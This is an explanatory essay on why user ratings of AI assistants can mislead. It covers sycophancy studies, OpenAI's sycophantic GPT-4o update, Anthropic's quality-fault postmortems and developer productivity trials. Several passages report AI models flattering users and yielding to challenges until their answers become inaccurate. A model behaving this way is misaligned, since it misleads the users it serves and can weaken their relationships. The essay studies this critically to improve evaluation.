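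Even a developer who really is faster with AI may give a rating that leaves out later problems with the code and the time colleagues spend reviewing it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, compares surveys, in which most developers felt more productive, with activity records that Faros AI had collected from 22,000 developers by May 2026. Individual gains had continued, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The records don't come from a randomised trial, so other changes at these companies may explain part of the trend.

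### What people reward in an agreeable AI

Advice about a quarrel can also affect the other person in it, who never rates the advice. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people rated sycophantic answers higher. But in the live experiment, where 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

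A developer who collected only the quality ratings would count the sycophantic model as an improvement. The other measures suggest a downside, though they are also self-reports, and nobody checked who later apologised. The researchers also couldn't establish who was at fault in the real conflicts. The experiment with hypothetical conflicts avoided this problem by using cases in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and its effects on both measures were larger.

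People may choose a flattering system without believing that its advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but not especially likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Their choice was therefore a poor measure of how useful the advice was, though it may have been a good measure of how well understood they felt.

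Making a model more flattering doesn't always raise its ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, another to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a default version no such instructions. They then repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

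About 400 people then used one version each, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the default, which was already quite agreeable. People therefore seem to have penalised disagreement more than they rewarded extra flattery. However, each study had about 50 people per version, so small differences could easily have gone undetected.

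Naveed and Fain call this a gap between accuracy and approval. But the accuracy scores came from factual questions, while users discussed opinions and emails, so they had little chance to see which version was more accurate. Another language model graded the final emails without knowing which version had helped and found no clear difference in quality, so preferring the more agreeable versions did not measurably reduce quality on these tasks.

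Some users notice excessive agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), several participants found an agreeable chatbot insincere or manipulative and trusted it less, and one compared it to a "yes man". Average ratings can hide this group if most other users are pleased.

The launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why favourable results from test sets and a user trial may add little to each other. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. The main safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of these measures was likely to reveal a model that agreed too readily with ordinary users.

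The expert testers who found the model slightly "off" were also reporting an impression. It turned out to be right, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. Blocking every launch that somebody dislikes would be impractical. It is better to turn such doubts into specific tests, and OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

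The timing of feedback also mattered. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can give a thumbs-up to a response that encourages them to quit their job long before they find out whether quitting was wise.

### When the complaints were right

Users can also notice a fault that the outside measures miss. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. It would have been easy to blame rising standards, since Chen and colleagues had found that Chatbot Arena voters became pickier about models that hadn't changed. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints were hard to tell apart from the normal variation in feedback. When the company investigated in late August, it found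 three technical faults:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- Another change that month exposed a fault that sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

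Expectation alone would therefore have been the wrong explanation. Unlike the models in the Chatbot Arena study, Claude had changed while its name stayed the same.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The effect on average scores may also have been too small to detect. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower an average accuracy score by at most 0.8 percentage points. A test of 1,000 questions on which a model scores 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so it would probably not reveal the fault.

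The fault could be much more obvious to individual users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, which made the complaints look contradictory.

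The routing error also created a natural blind test. Users didn't know which server had answered them, so their expectations should have been similar. Anthropic doesn't report whether misrouted answers received more thumbs-down clicks than other answers to similar requests on the same day. If they did, the server would explain the difference better than users' expectations would.

A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three product changes: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep most final responses within 100 words. At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. The length instruction had passed weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed that it had made the model worse at programming,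 with a 3% drop on one of them.

Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Dismissing accurate reports as imagination also discourages users from sending the examples that engineers need. But the real faults that were found didn't necessarily cause every complaint. People unaffected by the faults may have become suspicious of ordinary mistakes after reading other users' posts.

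### Outside measures can be wrong too

One objection to outside measures is that they only replace one fallible judgement with another. In the study by Chi and colleagues, for example, the two expert annotators agreed well on soothing (0.80) but much less on endorsement (0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64). The average lay rating of endorsement agreed with the average expert rating about as well (0.41) as the experts agreed with each other. The 60% detection rate uses only cases that both experts had marked, which are probably the clearest ones, and in subtler cases it may not be obvious who is right.

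The two language model judges in that study could share a blind spot, especially since they were judging text by another language model. Their endorsement ratings correlated at 0.75 with each other, but at only 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. Disagreement between the experts could also explain this gap. If single expert ratings correlate at 0.40, the average of two has a reliability of about 0.57. The formula $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the experts' average and the judge, then limits the expected correlation between them to about $\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.75} = 0.65$. The data are therefore compatible with there being no shared blind spot, but don't rule one out.

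Task outcomes depend heavily on the choice of task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on the same assigned task, and those with AI took about 21% less time. In METR's first trial, developers working on projects they already knew well took longer with AI. Both trials assigned AI at random, so the results may differ because of the tasks, tools and developers rather than an error in either trial. Counting code changes instead of time would not solve the problem, because a developer can split the same work into more changes.

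Even a precisely measured outcome may leave out something users value. For example, a developer may reasonably prefer a tool that saves effort but no time. So when ratings and outcomes disagree, as when style-adjusted rankings disagree with benchmarks or users disagree with annotators, the outcome isn't necessarily more reliable.

Agreement between measures is more informative when they are likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose the company's new assistant is no better than the old one, and each of three measures has a 20% chance of wrongly rating it higher. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only 0.8% of the time. If all three give longer answers higher scores, they may be wrong together as often as 20% of the time. User ratings, blinded expert coding and the share of problems solved are therefore a better combination than user ratings and two language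 model judges.

At least one measure must also be able to detect the fault. Evaluators can check this by planting known faults in a sample of answers and seeing which measures change. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguished a working version of its system from a broken one.

Disagreement between ratings and other measures can also suggest what to investigate. If the new assistant's ratings rise by 0.6 points while experts find that it endorses users' views more often and users solve no more problems, the company should look at agreement and tone before claiming that the advice is better. If ratings fall while the test scores stay level, it should check the logs and recent software changes before blaming users' expectations. It should also decide in advance which measure will count for which claim, because otherwise it will be tempted to publish whichever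 one looks best.
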